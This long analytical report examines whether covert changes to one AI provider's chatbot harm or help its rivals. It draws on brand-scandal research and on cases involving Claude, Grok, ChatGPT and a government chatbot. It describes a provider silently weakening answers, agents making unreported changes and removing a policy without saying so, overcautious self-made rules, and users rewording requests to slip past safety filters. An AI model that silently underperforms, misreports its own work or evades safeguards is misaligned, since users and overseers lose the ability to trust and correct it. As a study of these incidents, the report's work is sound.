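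By that reasoning, a hidden instruction at one company should hurt its rivals less than a software failure would, provided the public knows that a person gave the instruction. Early news reports might not make that clear. Users who hear only that "the AI" was steering people may expect the same from every chatbot, then narrow their suspicion as they learn more about the company's decision. No experiment has shown this sequence, but it follows from the two averages.

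Brand scandals do spread under some conditions, however. According to Longoni and colleagues' summary, Roehm and Tybout found in experiments that a scandal is more likely to hurt competitors if the company is typical of its category or if the scandal concerns something typical of the category. For example, a scandal over Burger King's hamburger meat could lower people's opinion of Wendy's, because both chains are known for hamburgers. A scandal over a leading AI provider covertly shaping its chatbot's answers would meet both conditions, because many people picture ChatGPT when they think of a chatbot, and every chatbot's basic function is to answer questions. A scandal over a feature that only one provider offers would give people less reason to suspect the others.

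### Volkswagen's hidden software

In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. The case resembles covert shaping in that the company acted deliberately, the deception was in software, and owners could not have found it by driving the car. An AI provider could similarly make its model behave well whenever someone appeared to be testing it.

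Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected other German carmakers. They used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change in sales at companies the scandal might have tainted with the change at similar companies outside that group over the same period. They also used a demand model, which estimates how buyers weigh price against everything else they value in a car, to express lost appeal in dollars.

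The scandal lowered what American consumers were willing to pay for vehicles from the other German makers (BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart) by an average of $2,057, which cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6 percent. Bachmann and colleagues also examined internet searches and the sentiment of Twitter posts, and both supported their interpretation that reputation was responsible, rather than some other change in the market.

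The scandal also brought other German brands some sales, because some buyers switched to them from Volkswagen. The 34.6 percent is an estimate of the reputational damage alone, so the combined effect on their sales was smaller. Spillover and switching occurred together, as expected from the earlier example of companies A and B, and this is why sales figures alone can mislead. A rival that gained some of Volkswagen's customers might have concluded that the scandal had done it no harm, even though it would have sold many more cars if its reputation had not been damaged.

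Buyers seem to have sorted carmakers by country. German companies had long benefited from a shared reputation for engineering, but it became a liability when the best-selling of them turned out to have cheated. An INSEAD Knowledge article about the study advises companies to prepare for such a crisis, especially if they have long shared a reputation.

AI providers have had much less time than German carmakers to build a common reputation. However, a car buyer who lost trust in German engineering could choose a Japanese or American car, while someone who lost trust in the leading American chatbots would have less obvious alternatives. Chinese models are one possibility, but they may not reassure a person worried about covert influence.

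The comparison with carmakers is also limited because replacing a car is expensive. Few people trade in a new car because of a news story, so the German makers mostly lost future buyers. A chatbot user can switch the same evening or try two services side by side, which should make the gain to rivals larger and quicker.

Some of the suspicion proved justified. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US claims that it had cheated on emissions tests with its own diesels. Buyers who thought less of Mercedes in 2015 had no direct evidence against it, but they were right to treat Volkswagen's conduct as a clue.

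### Data breaches and the size of the offense

Rivals may do better when the offense is serious. Martin, Borah and Palmatier (2017), in *Data Privacy*, studied the stock-market effects of data breaches at 414 public companies. A breach at one company also tended to hurt its close rivals. But the more severe the breach, the more it hurt the company that suffered it and the more it helped the rival.

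This is likely because a minor breach gives customers little reason to leave but reminds investors that every company in the industry holds sensitive data. A severe breach drives customers away, and most of them need another supplier. If this holds for AI, vague rumors that a provider is tampering with its answers could harm its competitors more than a documented scandal would.

Two differences make that uncertain. In a typical breach, an outsider breaks in and the company is at fault for poor security, while covert shaping is the company's own act. Like the INSEAD study of accounting scandals, the research also measured stock values, not customers' trust.

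### Denials and disclosure

A competitor that fears spillover from a scandal will want to publicly deny doing the same thing. Roehm and Tybout also tested this, and found that a denial helps if the scandal has already damaged beliefs about the competitor, but can backfire if it hasn't. People who had not connected the competitor with the scandal may start to wonder why it is denying anything.

Company B would therefore need to know what its own users believe before it responds to an exposé of company A, and those users may disagree with each other. A public denial that reassures the most suspicious users could also make others suspicious for the first time. B could answer worried customers individually, but a large provider would find it hard to keep those answers private.

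How a hidden practice comes to light also affects the damage. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organizations that use AI in their work. Those who disclosed it lost trust compared with those who said nothing, but those exposed by someone else lost more. This means that an AI provider will lose some trust if it announces a change to its answers, and will lose more if it hides the change and is exposed. Since users can rarely detect covert shaping themselves, a provider that thinks only of its own reputation may decide to hide the change.

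These experiments measured trust in the party that used AI, not in its competitors. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports a result from the *British Journal of Psychology* that gives some idea of how competitors might fare. People who directly compared disclosed and secret use of AI viewed disclosed use more favorably. Users could make a similar comparison if they learned that A had hidden its changes while B had announced its own. B might have lost some trust when it made the announcement, but its openness could win it customers once A's secrecy became known.

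## The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 and the sabotage accusations that followed

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page system card that it would weaken some answers about building AI without telling the people who received them. It dropped the secrecy a day later, after AI researchers reacted angrily. In November, when some users accused Claude of sabotaging their projects, screenshots of the paragraph circulated again.

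Users could easily have moved to a rival in both cases, so the two episodes give some idea of whether distrust of one AI provider hurts or helps the others. Most of the evidence is online posts by people who build AI for a living. They know far more about the technology than the average user, and many use several providers' models.

### What Anthropic did to the answers

The hidden limit applied to requests about developing the most advanced AI models. In the original passage, which Willison quoted, Anthropic gave three examples: systems for a model's first and largest round of training, infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of machine learning chips. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

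Fable 5 still answered flagged requests, but Anthropic used the three serving-time techniques described earlier to make the answers less useful. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of these techniques caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of the model, along with signs of apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase those signs, but that finding does not measure how much worse the answers became.

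Some accounts wrongly describe the hidden limit as a defense against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's original text grouped distillation with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the subjects on which users would see a notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also errs in writing that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. The visible safeguards worked that way, but Anthropic had ruled it out for the hidden one. Users diverted to an older model get that model's best attempt, whereas users affected by the hidden limit got a deliberately weakened answer under Fable 5's name.

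Anthropic said it set the limits because Claude might speed up other developers building powerful systems without matching safeguards, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but an automatic limit would also stop people who ignored the terms. After the backlash, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic also wanted to protect the American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, for example by not helping adversaries optimize their own chips.

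The criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that an Anthropic spokesperson apologized on June 10 and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, using the same fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 as its other safeguards. On June 11 the company rewrote the system card to match and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front.

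### The arguments for and against hiding it

A visible safeguard shows a notice when it is triggered, so people who want to evade it can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes one user who claimed to get research past the filters by never using the word "improve," and another who had removed every mention of adversaries, though both may have been joking. To withstand such probing, a visible safeguard has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Anthropic's developer team gave this as its reason for the secrecy. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms.

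Broad, visible filters lowered Fable 5's performance in Anthropic's own tests. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of coding tasks, Fable 5 triggered a safety refusal in 20.9 percent of trials, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 averaged 84.3 percent, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards.

In the post, thezvi presents this case sympathetically but rejects it because far more people will worry about a hidden limit than will encounter it. If Anthropic alters 0.03 percent of answers and users come to doubt 3 percent, they will doubt 100 answers for every one altered. On this view, openly diverting ten times as many requests would do less harm, since everyone else could stop wondering whether their answers had been altered. Many people on Twitter were already confident that the true rate was much higher than 0.03 percent, and they had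 no way to check.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is misaligned by definition. He said he could no longer trust the best model in the world for his own work. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports the more practical complaint that users might have paid for a model that wasn't doing what they expected.

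Other critics doubted the motive. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He proposed that the leading company instead stop using its top model for such work and let others have it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopoly. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect, quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

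A company can both worry about safety and want to hold back competitors, so the criticism doesn't settle Anthropic's motive. Lambert's question about the method is harder to answer. If this danger mattered so much, why didn't Anthropic build a visible classifier for it, as it had for biology? Anthropic said it wanted to launch quickly, which amounts to admitting that it put speed ahead of telling users.

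Some people also thought the limit was wider than it was. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that Claude would become "a bit dumb" when helping with the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic had described a much narrower target, but medical researchers had only the company's statement to rely on.

### The accusations of November 2026

On November 24 the startup founder Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for research. He meant machine learning research, as Pearl explains in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026). Schirano had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage that passed Claude's work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon instead. He also wanted Anthropic "held accountable," according to Deccan Chronicle's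 *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026).

Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse posted a comparison of two small models, one trained for 24,000 steps under Claude and the other for only 4,000 under Gemini Neon. Astropulse then asked Gemini to audit other projects Claude had worked on, and Gemini reported "active decisions" to slow the tools down. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the dispute, notes that a discussion of the claims on the forum Hacker News drew more than 600 points.

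Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company called Keeper AI, wrote that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. The records he posted appear to describe an agent that agreed to add a policy on race, then removed it without reporting the removal. If the records are accurate, the agent misled its user, whatever the cause. But the complaint had little to do with AI research, and a dating app doesn't compete with Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that Claude had learned in training to avoid sorting people by race.

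Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work." He thought some of the reports showed what the company calls overcaution, in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it has made for itself during a long task. According to Cornelißen's summary, Arbus added that this also happens with Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't have the newer model's limits on AI research. He invited users to send their session IDs so Anthropic could investigate.

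Claude Fable 5.2, the newer model, did have a deliberate limit, and Anthropic had announced it at launch. The company said that it had held back certain skills in training, including improving the architecture of language models and optimizing kernels, the small programs that make AI chips run efficiently. In those areas Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5. Anthropic also stated that ordinary machine learning research and coding were unaffected, and that it did not alter these abilities while the model was answering. The measures are easy to confuse:

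| Measure | Subject | Effect on the answer | What users were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit, June 2026 | Frontier AI development | Fable 5 gave a weakened answer | A paragraph in the system card, but no notice with the answer |
| Its replacement, June 2026 | The same | Opus 4.8 answered, or the API refused | A notice each time |
| Training limit in Fable 5.2 | Mainly kernels and model architecture | The model was less skilled for everyone | The launch announcement |
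| Fallback in Fable 5.2 | A few topics, such as kernels for some unusual chips | Opus 5 answered | A notice each time |

The training limit is easier for outsiders to check than the June measure was, because it doesn't depend on who is asking. They can test Fable 5.2 on kernel work and compare it with other models. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) notes that it does score below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on a benchmark of AI development. Cornelißen points out that the limit may also affect work that users think of as ordinary machine learning. But a user who hasn't read the announcement will see only poor code, and could correctly conclude that Anthropic had made the model worse at the task while mistakenly believing it had done so secretly.

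Nobody had documented sabotage. Breunig, who founded the startup Cmpnd, wrote on November 27 that the evidence consisted of screenshots and hearsay, with no complete logs or repeatable experiments. *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that after Xinya Du corrected an experiment on the alleged sabotage, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 7 percent. The model had in fact written about a quarter more code.

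Breunig had a more ordinary explanation. While running his own experiments, he found that an offhand remark or a note for later could lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and run the experiment again. He largely fixed this with written instructions to freeze the variables and test one thing at a time. He had had similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT, the Chinese GLM, and models whose safeguards had been removed. Developers train agents to make decisions without constantly asking permission, and a user who discovers a bad decision hours later may well mistake it for malice.

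Confusion may also arise when a model gives up. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card as showing that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of research tests. A researcher who expected results could easily conclude that the model was holding back on purpose.

None of this disproves the accusations. Anthropic denies them, but it is the accused company, and outsiders cannot check its denial. Still, ordinary errors, overcaution and the announced limit could explain most of the evidence the accusers offered.

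### Why a rival's model makes a weak auditor

Astropulse's audit was appealing because a long coding project contains more decisions than one person can review, and Google's model is independent of Anthropic. But a model asked to find sabotage in a large project will probably find something to report, because every large project contains choices that slow it down. Even if it finds a line of code that wastes time, it can't tell from that line whether Claude made a mistake, followed a vague instruction or meant to do harm.

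Some made-up figures show how little such a report may be worth. Suppose that 5 percent of disappointing projects really were sabotaged, and that an auditor told to look for sabotage reports it in 80 percent of those and in 60 percent of the rest. After a positive report, the chance of sabotage is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.066, or about 7 percent.

The report has barely changed the probability. The probability would exceed one half only if the auditor raised false alarms in at most about 4 percent of innocent projects. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for Gemini or any other model used in this way.

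Claude's own confessions are no better evidence. Schirano said that Claude, when confronted, would admit to "a mistake" but not explain it. Breunig replies that a model will nearly always apologize to an angry user, even for a good decision, and suggests that readers test this by acting angry after a model has done excellent work.

The comparison of training runs included only one run by each assistant, so it can't distinguish sabotage from a poor choice of settings, even if the model that Gemini trained was better after a sixth of the steps. A fairer test would give several assistants the same AI research task many times, along with an unrelated task of similar difficulty, and hide which assistant produced each result. If Claude did badly only on AI research, that would suggest a limit of some kind, but the cause could still be the limit announced for Fable 5.2.

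Using Gemini as the auditor also meant trusting Google. Anyone who thought every provider was secretly altering answers would have no reason to believe Gemini's report.

### What each episode did to rivals

The clearest sign that competitors gained is that Schirano sent his work to OpenAI and Google. Astropulse also turned to Google. Both had reason to be wary of those companies. Anthropic says bans on using a model to build competing AI are standard in the industry, so its rivals have a similar motive to hinder AI researchers. In their posts, as reported, neither man treated this as a reason to stay away. But both were heavy users who already had access to other models, so their choices are weak evidence of how many people switched.

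The June episode produced more suspicion of the industry as a whole. thezvi, who argued that people were overreacting, wrote that every AI company, including those that make open models, inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see. This was meant to make Anthropic look less unusual, but readers could equally conclude that no AI company should be trusted. Ball's remark about monopoly also referred to "labs" in general, and Forethought took the case as a warning about techniques any provider could use.

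Lambert's answer was to leave closed models altogether. He called for "intelligence that we can trust," which users could also modify and control, and said the episode had galvanized the people he knew who were building open models. Nvidia had released a large open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, a week earlier. A person who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't have to worry about a provider changing it while it answers, but its developer could still have trained a hidden aim into it. Lambert already preferred open models, and his main argument was that no private company should control such a powerful technology. He didn't accuse OpenAI or Google of doing what Anthropic had done. His response therefore fits the common-cause view at least as well as spillover.

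Engadget notes that Anthropic had presented itself as a more ethical and researcher-friendly alternative to OpenAI. Customers who had chosen Anthropic for that reason lost their reason to stay, which helps OpenAI. But they might also have concluded that if even a company with that reputation would hide limits on its model, other providers would too.

Competitors' public remarks in November did little to exploit the accusations. 虎嗅网 reports that Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, and Google DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis took the opportunity to promote a "hall monitor" AI that would watch groups of agents and report any that overstepped. They joked about a benchmark called KarenBench, which would measure how readily a model informs on bad AI. Their remarks treated misbehaving agents as a problem for the whole industry and did not address what a company might do to its own model's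 answers.

Usage figures can't show how users reacted to the hidden limit, because other events also affected usage that summer. Demand after the June launch was strong enough that Anthropic reset its usage limits across products, according to the newsletter Latent Space, but most of those users had probably never heard of the hidden limit. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12 because of a US export-control directive, so anyone who stopped using the model that week may have had no choice. Microsoft had a separate reason to restrict Fable 5 internally: Anthropic stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days.

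Anthropic later restored access, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. By July 12, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing on how much they let subscribers use. Willison (2026) described Anthropic extending Fable 5 on its paid plans while OpenAI loosened its own limits and seemed confident that it wouldn't have to ration GPT-5.6 in the same way. A developer who moved to OpenAI that month could have done so just for the larger allowance.

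### Whether June made November easier to believe

The June decision almost certainly contributed to the later sabotage accusations. That month, thezvi warned that whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, someone would suspect sabotage. Lambert wrote on June 11 that the reversal addressed his main concern but did not fully repair the damage. Five months later, people were sharing screenshots of the withdrawn system card as if it described the current model, and Arbus had to explain that it was out of date. Breunig blames the low trust in Anthropic among people at the forefront of AI largely on the June decision, and sees the new claims as proof that trust had not recovered.

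The suspicion was reasonable up to a point. Before June, anyone claiming that Anthropic secretly weakened answers about AI research would have had to assume that the company was willing and able to do so. Anthropic's own document confirmed both, but it didn't show that the company had started again after apologizing and stating publicly that it no longer altered these abilities while the model was answering, and it had no bearing on a dating app.

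The events of June were only part of what made the claims believable. Developers had complained earlier in the year about undisclosed changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the training limit in Fable 5.2 gave them a current reason to think the company was holding something back. Nobody measured what users believed before and after each event, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Still, Breunig had seen GPT and GLM make the same kind of silent changes as Claude, yet the claims that spread in November were about Claude.

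## Undisclosed changes at other times and other companies since 2025

People have accused several chatbots, including Claude, of hiding something. Since early 2025, users and reporters have found or suspected undisclosed changes in Elon Musk's Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Code and the US government's America.gov chatbot.

| Incident | What changed | Was it deliberate? | Who noticed | What the operator admitted | Rivals |
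|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An instruction to ignore some criticism of Musk and Trump | Yes, by one employee, according to xAI | Users who read the prompt | The instruction, but no role for Musk | xAI pointed to the employee's past at OpenAI |
| Grok, May 2025 | An instruction about South Africa | Yes, but xAI called it unauthorized | Users who got strange answers | The change to the prompt | OpenAI's chief executive mocked xAI |
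| ChatGPT routing, September 2025 | The model that answered some messages | Yes | Users | The routing, a day later | No known effect |
| ChatGPT ads, early 2026 | Nothing that anyone has confirmed | Not applicable | Users who suspected paid placements | Only a plan to test ads | Several already showed ads |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Reasoning effort, memory and reply length | Two changes were, and one was a bug | Developers | All three, after weeks of complaints | Some customers canceled, which may have helped OpenAI |
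| America.gov, September 2026 | Answers about the 2020 election and other topics | Unknown | Reporters | Nothing specific | Suspicion fell on the administration |

Nobody seems to have measured trust in the rivals before and after any of these incidents, so the last column is based on what people said and did in public.

### Grok's instructions

Musk's AI company, xAI, used to let users read Grok's system prompt. In February 2025, several of them found a line telling the chatbot to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out. He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture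 yet," which put some of the blame on a competitor. In a reply reported by eWeek, Babuschkin said code reviewers had missed the change too. Even if all of this is true, one employee could change what Grok told people about the company's owner.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* describes a lecture on the subject under a video of a kitten playing with water in a sink. Nolan and Smith (2025) asked Grok for an explanation, and its answer, reported in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, attributed the behavior to an instruction from xAI. Like Claude's confessions, this answer was weak evidence, but xAI then confirmed part of it. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said an unauthorized change to the prompt had directed Grok to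 give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. The February case shows that this can work, but only if the published prompts are complete. After Grok produced antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend "politically correct" people. That line did not appear anywhere in the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. xAI was updating the public copy by hand.

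People object to published instructions too. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports complaints from that same July about a new instruction for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

Grok's answers could also favor Musk without an instruction to do so. When people asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and tried to match it. xAI attributed this to the model's reasoning that it had no opinions as an AI but had been made by xAI, in an explanation quoted by Willison (2025). A user who found Musk's views in the answer could easily have suspected a hidden instruction.

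### ChatGPT's router and the ads people thought they saw

OpenAI announced on September 2, 2025 that ChatGPT would send some conversations to a different model if the user seemed to be in "acute distress." On September 27 a user posted evidence on X that ChatGPT was passing messages to an undocumented model named gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a router. Turley said the router could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics," and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that this covered much more than acute distress, and that users would notice the switch only if they asked.

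In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), Lex, an angry ChatGPT user, examined 48 exchanges. The most telling example is a pair of requests to shorten a reply. ChatGPT left the plain request with the model the user had chosen, but rerouted a version that began with "That's amazing" and a pet name. Lex calls the evidence irrefutable, which is too strong for one person's chats, but the pair does suggest that the router could react to affection as well as distress. Lex analyzed the data with a locally run model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

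TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who thought OpenAI was secretly giving them inferior models. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user objects that the screen still showed GPT-4o after GPT-5 had replaced it. The user could accept GPT-5 but wanted to know which model was answering. Another forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, reports that OpenAI has since described a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under rerouted replies.

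The same forum user described an emotional bond with GPT-4o, a model no competitor offered. Some of the angriest customers therefore had little reason to leave, and a rival could not have won them over just by being more transparent.

A few months later, some users believed they saw paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. The security expert Schneier mentions "rampant speculation" about this in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the free version, which gave people a reason to wonder about every brand name in an answer. However, Schneier cites no confirmed case of a hidden ad, and participants in the advertising experiments described earlier were poor at spotting them.

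Users who moved to a rival might still have seen ads. Perplexity had begun experimenting with them in 2024, Microsoft had added them to Copilot, and Google and Amazon were showing them in their AI products. Schneier blames these companies' shared business model, which fits the common-cause view. He also thinks a provider could stand out by making commitments that users can verify.

### How product changes made Claude Code's users suspicious

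In March and April 2026 many developers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. A popular theory was that Anthropic had deliberately weakened it to save computing power, perhaps for its larger new model, Mythos. On April 23 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used less reasoning effort by default. Anthropic wanted faster replies, and its tests had shown only a slight drop in intelligence. On March 26, engineers tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by deleting Claude's old reasoning. A bug repeated the deletion on every new turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10. Then, from April 16 to April 20, a line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between actions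 and usually to 100 in its final reply. In one of Anthropic's later tests, this lowered performance by 3 percent.

Only the bug was unintended. Anthropic says it explained the reduced effort in a dialog box inside the product, though many users felt the company hadn't drawn enough attention to it. Its report mentions no notice for the word limit. If there was none, the limit was covert shaping, even if its purpose was ordinary.

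The timing made it look plausible that Anthropic was degrading Claude on purpose to save capacity. On the day the bug shipped, Anthropic also announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster at busy times because demand was growing. The bug probably drained allowances too. A developer who ran out early while Claude kept forgetting things had just read that Anthropic was short of capacity. Anthropic later introduced the word limit alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so users couldn't tell which had made an answer worse.

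Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude was reasoning less and editing files before it had read enough of them, according to VentureBeat. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had started hiding Claude's reasoning from the screen, which made it look as if there was less of it. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes, so her measurements may have been misleading, or an earlier change may have contributed. On February 9, Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how much to reason, a change the April report doesn't discuss.

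Other evidence was weaker. On April 12 the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent on its accuracy test, and said this proved that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model (a gaming term for deliberately weakening something). The software researcher Paul Calcraft noticed that the first run had used six tasks and the second had used 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had slipped only from 87.6 to 85.4 percent. None of the three changes was active between April 10 and April 16, when BridgeMind posted its result. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another possibility, that people had grown used to Claude and started noticing its flaws.

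Anthropic insists that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true even when a change to the product around the model reduces how much it reasons, which still gives developers worse code. The company was also slow to admit a problem. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that it at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers said they felt "gaslit."

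Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, accepted that the complaints reflected real problems and that the models had not caused them. Others still suspected that a shortage of computing power was behind them, and in May Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, asked whether the shortage had turned Anthropic hostile to developers. Anthropic's account of three mistakes could not settle this, because the company did have a shortage and outsiders couldn't see how it was managing it.

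Competitors stood to gain from the complaints. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of them joined in the allegations of deliberate weakening. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power. Some customers said they had canceled. On the day of Anthropic's report, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and announced that its coding tool, Codex, had 4 million active users.

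That figure doesn't show how many came from Claude or why. The security company Veracode found that OpenAI's models introduced vulnerabilities in about 30 percent of coding tasks, compared with 52 percent for Opus 4.7, so even someone who trusted both companies equally would have a good reason to switch. Earlier in the year, many users had moved from ChatGPT to Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense.

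### The America.gov chatbot

President Trump launched America.gov on September 29, 2026, to help people find government services. Its chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and on the first day it contradicted several of his claims, including that he had won the 2020 election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that, while he was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions." The headline says the White House made it stop, but the article says only that the site changed its answers.

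At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked the chatbot who won the 2020 election and got a refusal, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Joe Biden had won (*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, 2026). By the time Lotz published the article that day, the chatbot was giving its original kind of answer again. It had also kept contradicting Trump about inflation, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

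David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that chance can determine whether a model answers or declines a borderline political question. The two models may treat the question differently, and the site can reuse a saved answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, also thought chance was a possible explanation, but said the site's restrictions could be steering answers toward what the president or his party wants. The White House said it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, but neither confirmed nor denied a change.

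Users could see the refusals, unlike the planted opinions in Grok's answers, but not the reason for them. A provider's customer can also write its own instructions, so people who distrust the answers on America.gov may blame the government and think no worse of Google or xAI.

### Did people blame the owner or the industry?

Commentary on Grok's South Africa answers raised suspicions about Musk and xAI in particular, and also about chatbots in general. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* places the answers in a longer history of questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had meddled with the chatbot for political reasons. In The Week's *What Elon Musk's Grok AI controversy reveals about chatbots*, the Forbes journalist Emily Baker-White similarly describes xAI as existing to advance Musk's worldview and make him money, but she also warns that chatbots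 in general are products and are not neutral.

Other commentators raised concerns about AI chatbots in general. Paul Graham, a cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that it would be very bad if the people who control "widely used AIs" editorialized through them. DW used the Grok episode to ask how reliable chatbots' answers are, and TechCentral reported growing concern that people could manipulate chatbots to spread misleading content. This commentary shows that commentators readily generalized from Grok to other chatbots, but not that users trusted those chatbots any less. Journalists also have a reason to present a story about one chatbot as relevant to people who use another.

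Four months before OpenAI had to explain its router, its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not seem to expect suspicion of xAI to spread to his own company. He shared Graham's post and imitated Grok's malfunction, joking that he was sure xAI would provide "a full and transparent explanation soon."

The motive may have affected how far suspicion spread. Musk's political opinions are his own, but every provider needs money and computing power, so Schneier could easily extend his suspicion from ChatGPT to Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Amazon. In April, Anthropic told Nolan that computing power was "a constraint across the entire industry." It was explaining its outages and limits, but a reader who already suspected Anthropic of rationing quality could take the statement as a reason to suspect its rivals too.

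Even so, one company's scandal did not automatically count as evidence against the next. Nolan, Axios and VentureBeat covered the Claude Code complaints without mentioning Grok's prompts or ChatGPT's router. Nolan compared Anthropic's conduct with its promises of transparency and presented OpenAI as the company that stood to benefit.

### The cases that never became public

This list can't show how often providers covertly alter answers, or which of them does it most. People discovered Grok's February instruction because xAI let users read the prompt. The May instruction worked so badly that people noticed it in answers about baseball. A subtler instruction in an unpublished prompt might never have been reported.

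Companies that publish more may look worse because outsiders can discover more of their hidden changes. Of the eight AI companies in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading chatbots. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies did not. If one provider made ten hidden changes and outsiders discovered six, while a more secretive provider made 40 and outsiders discovered two, the first would look three times as bad in the news despite making a quarter as many changes.

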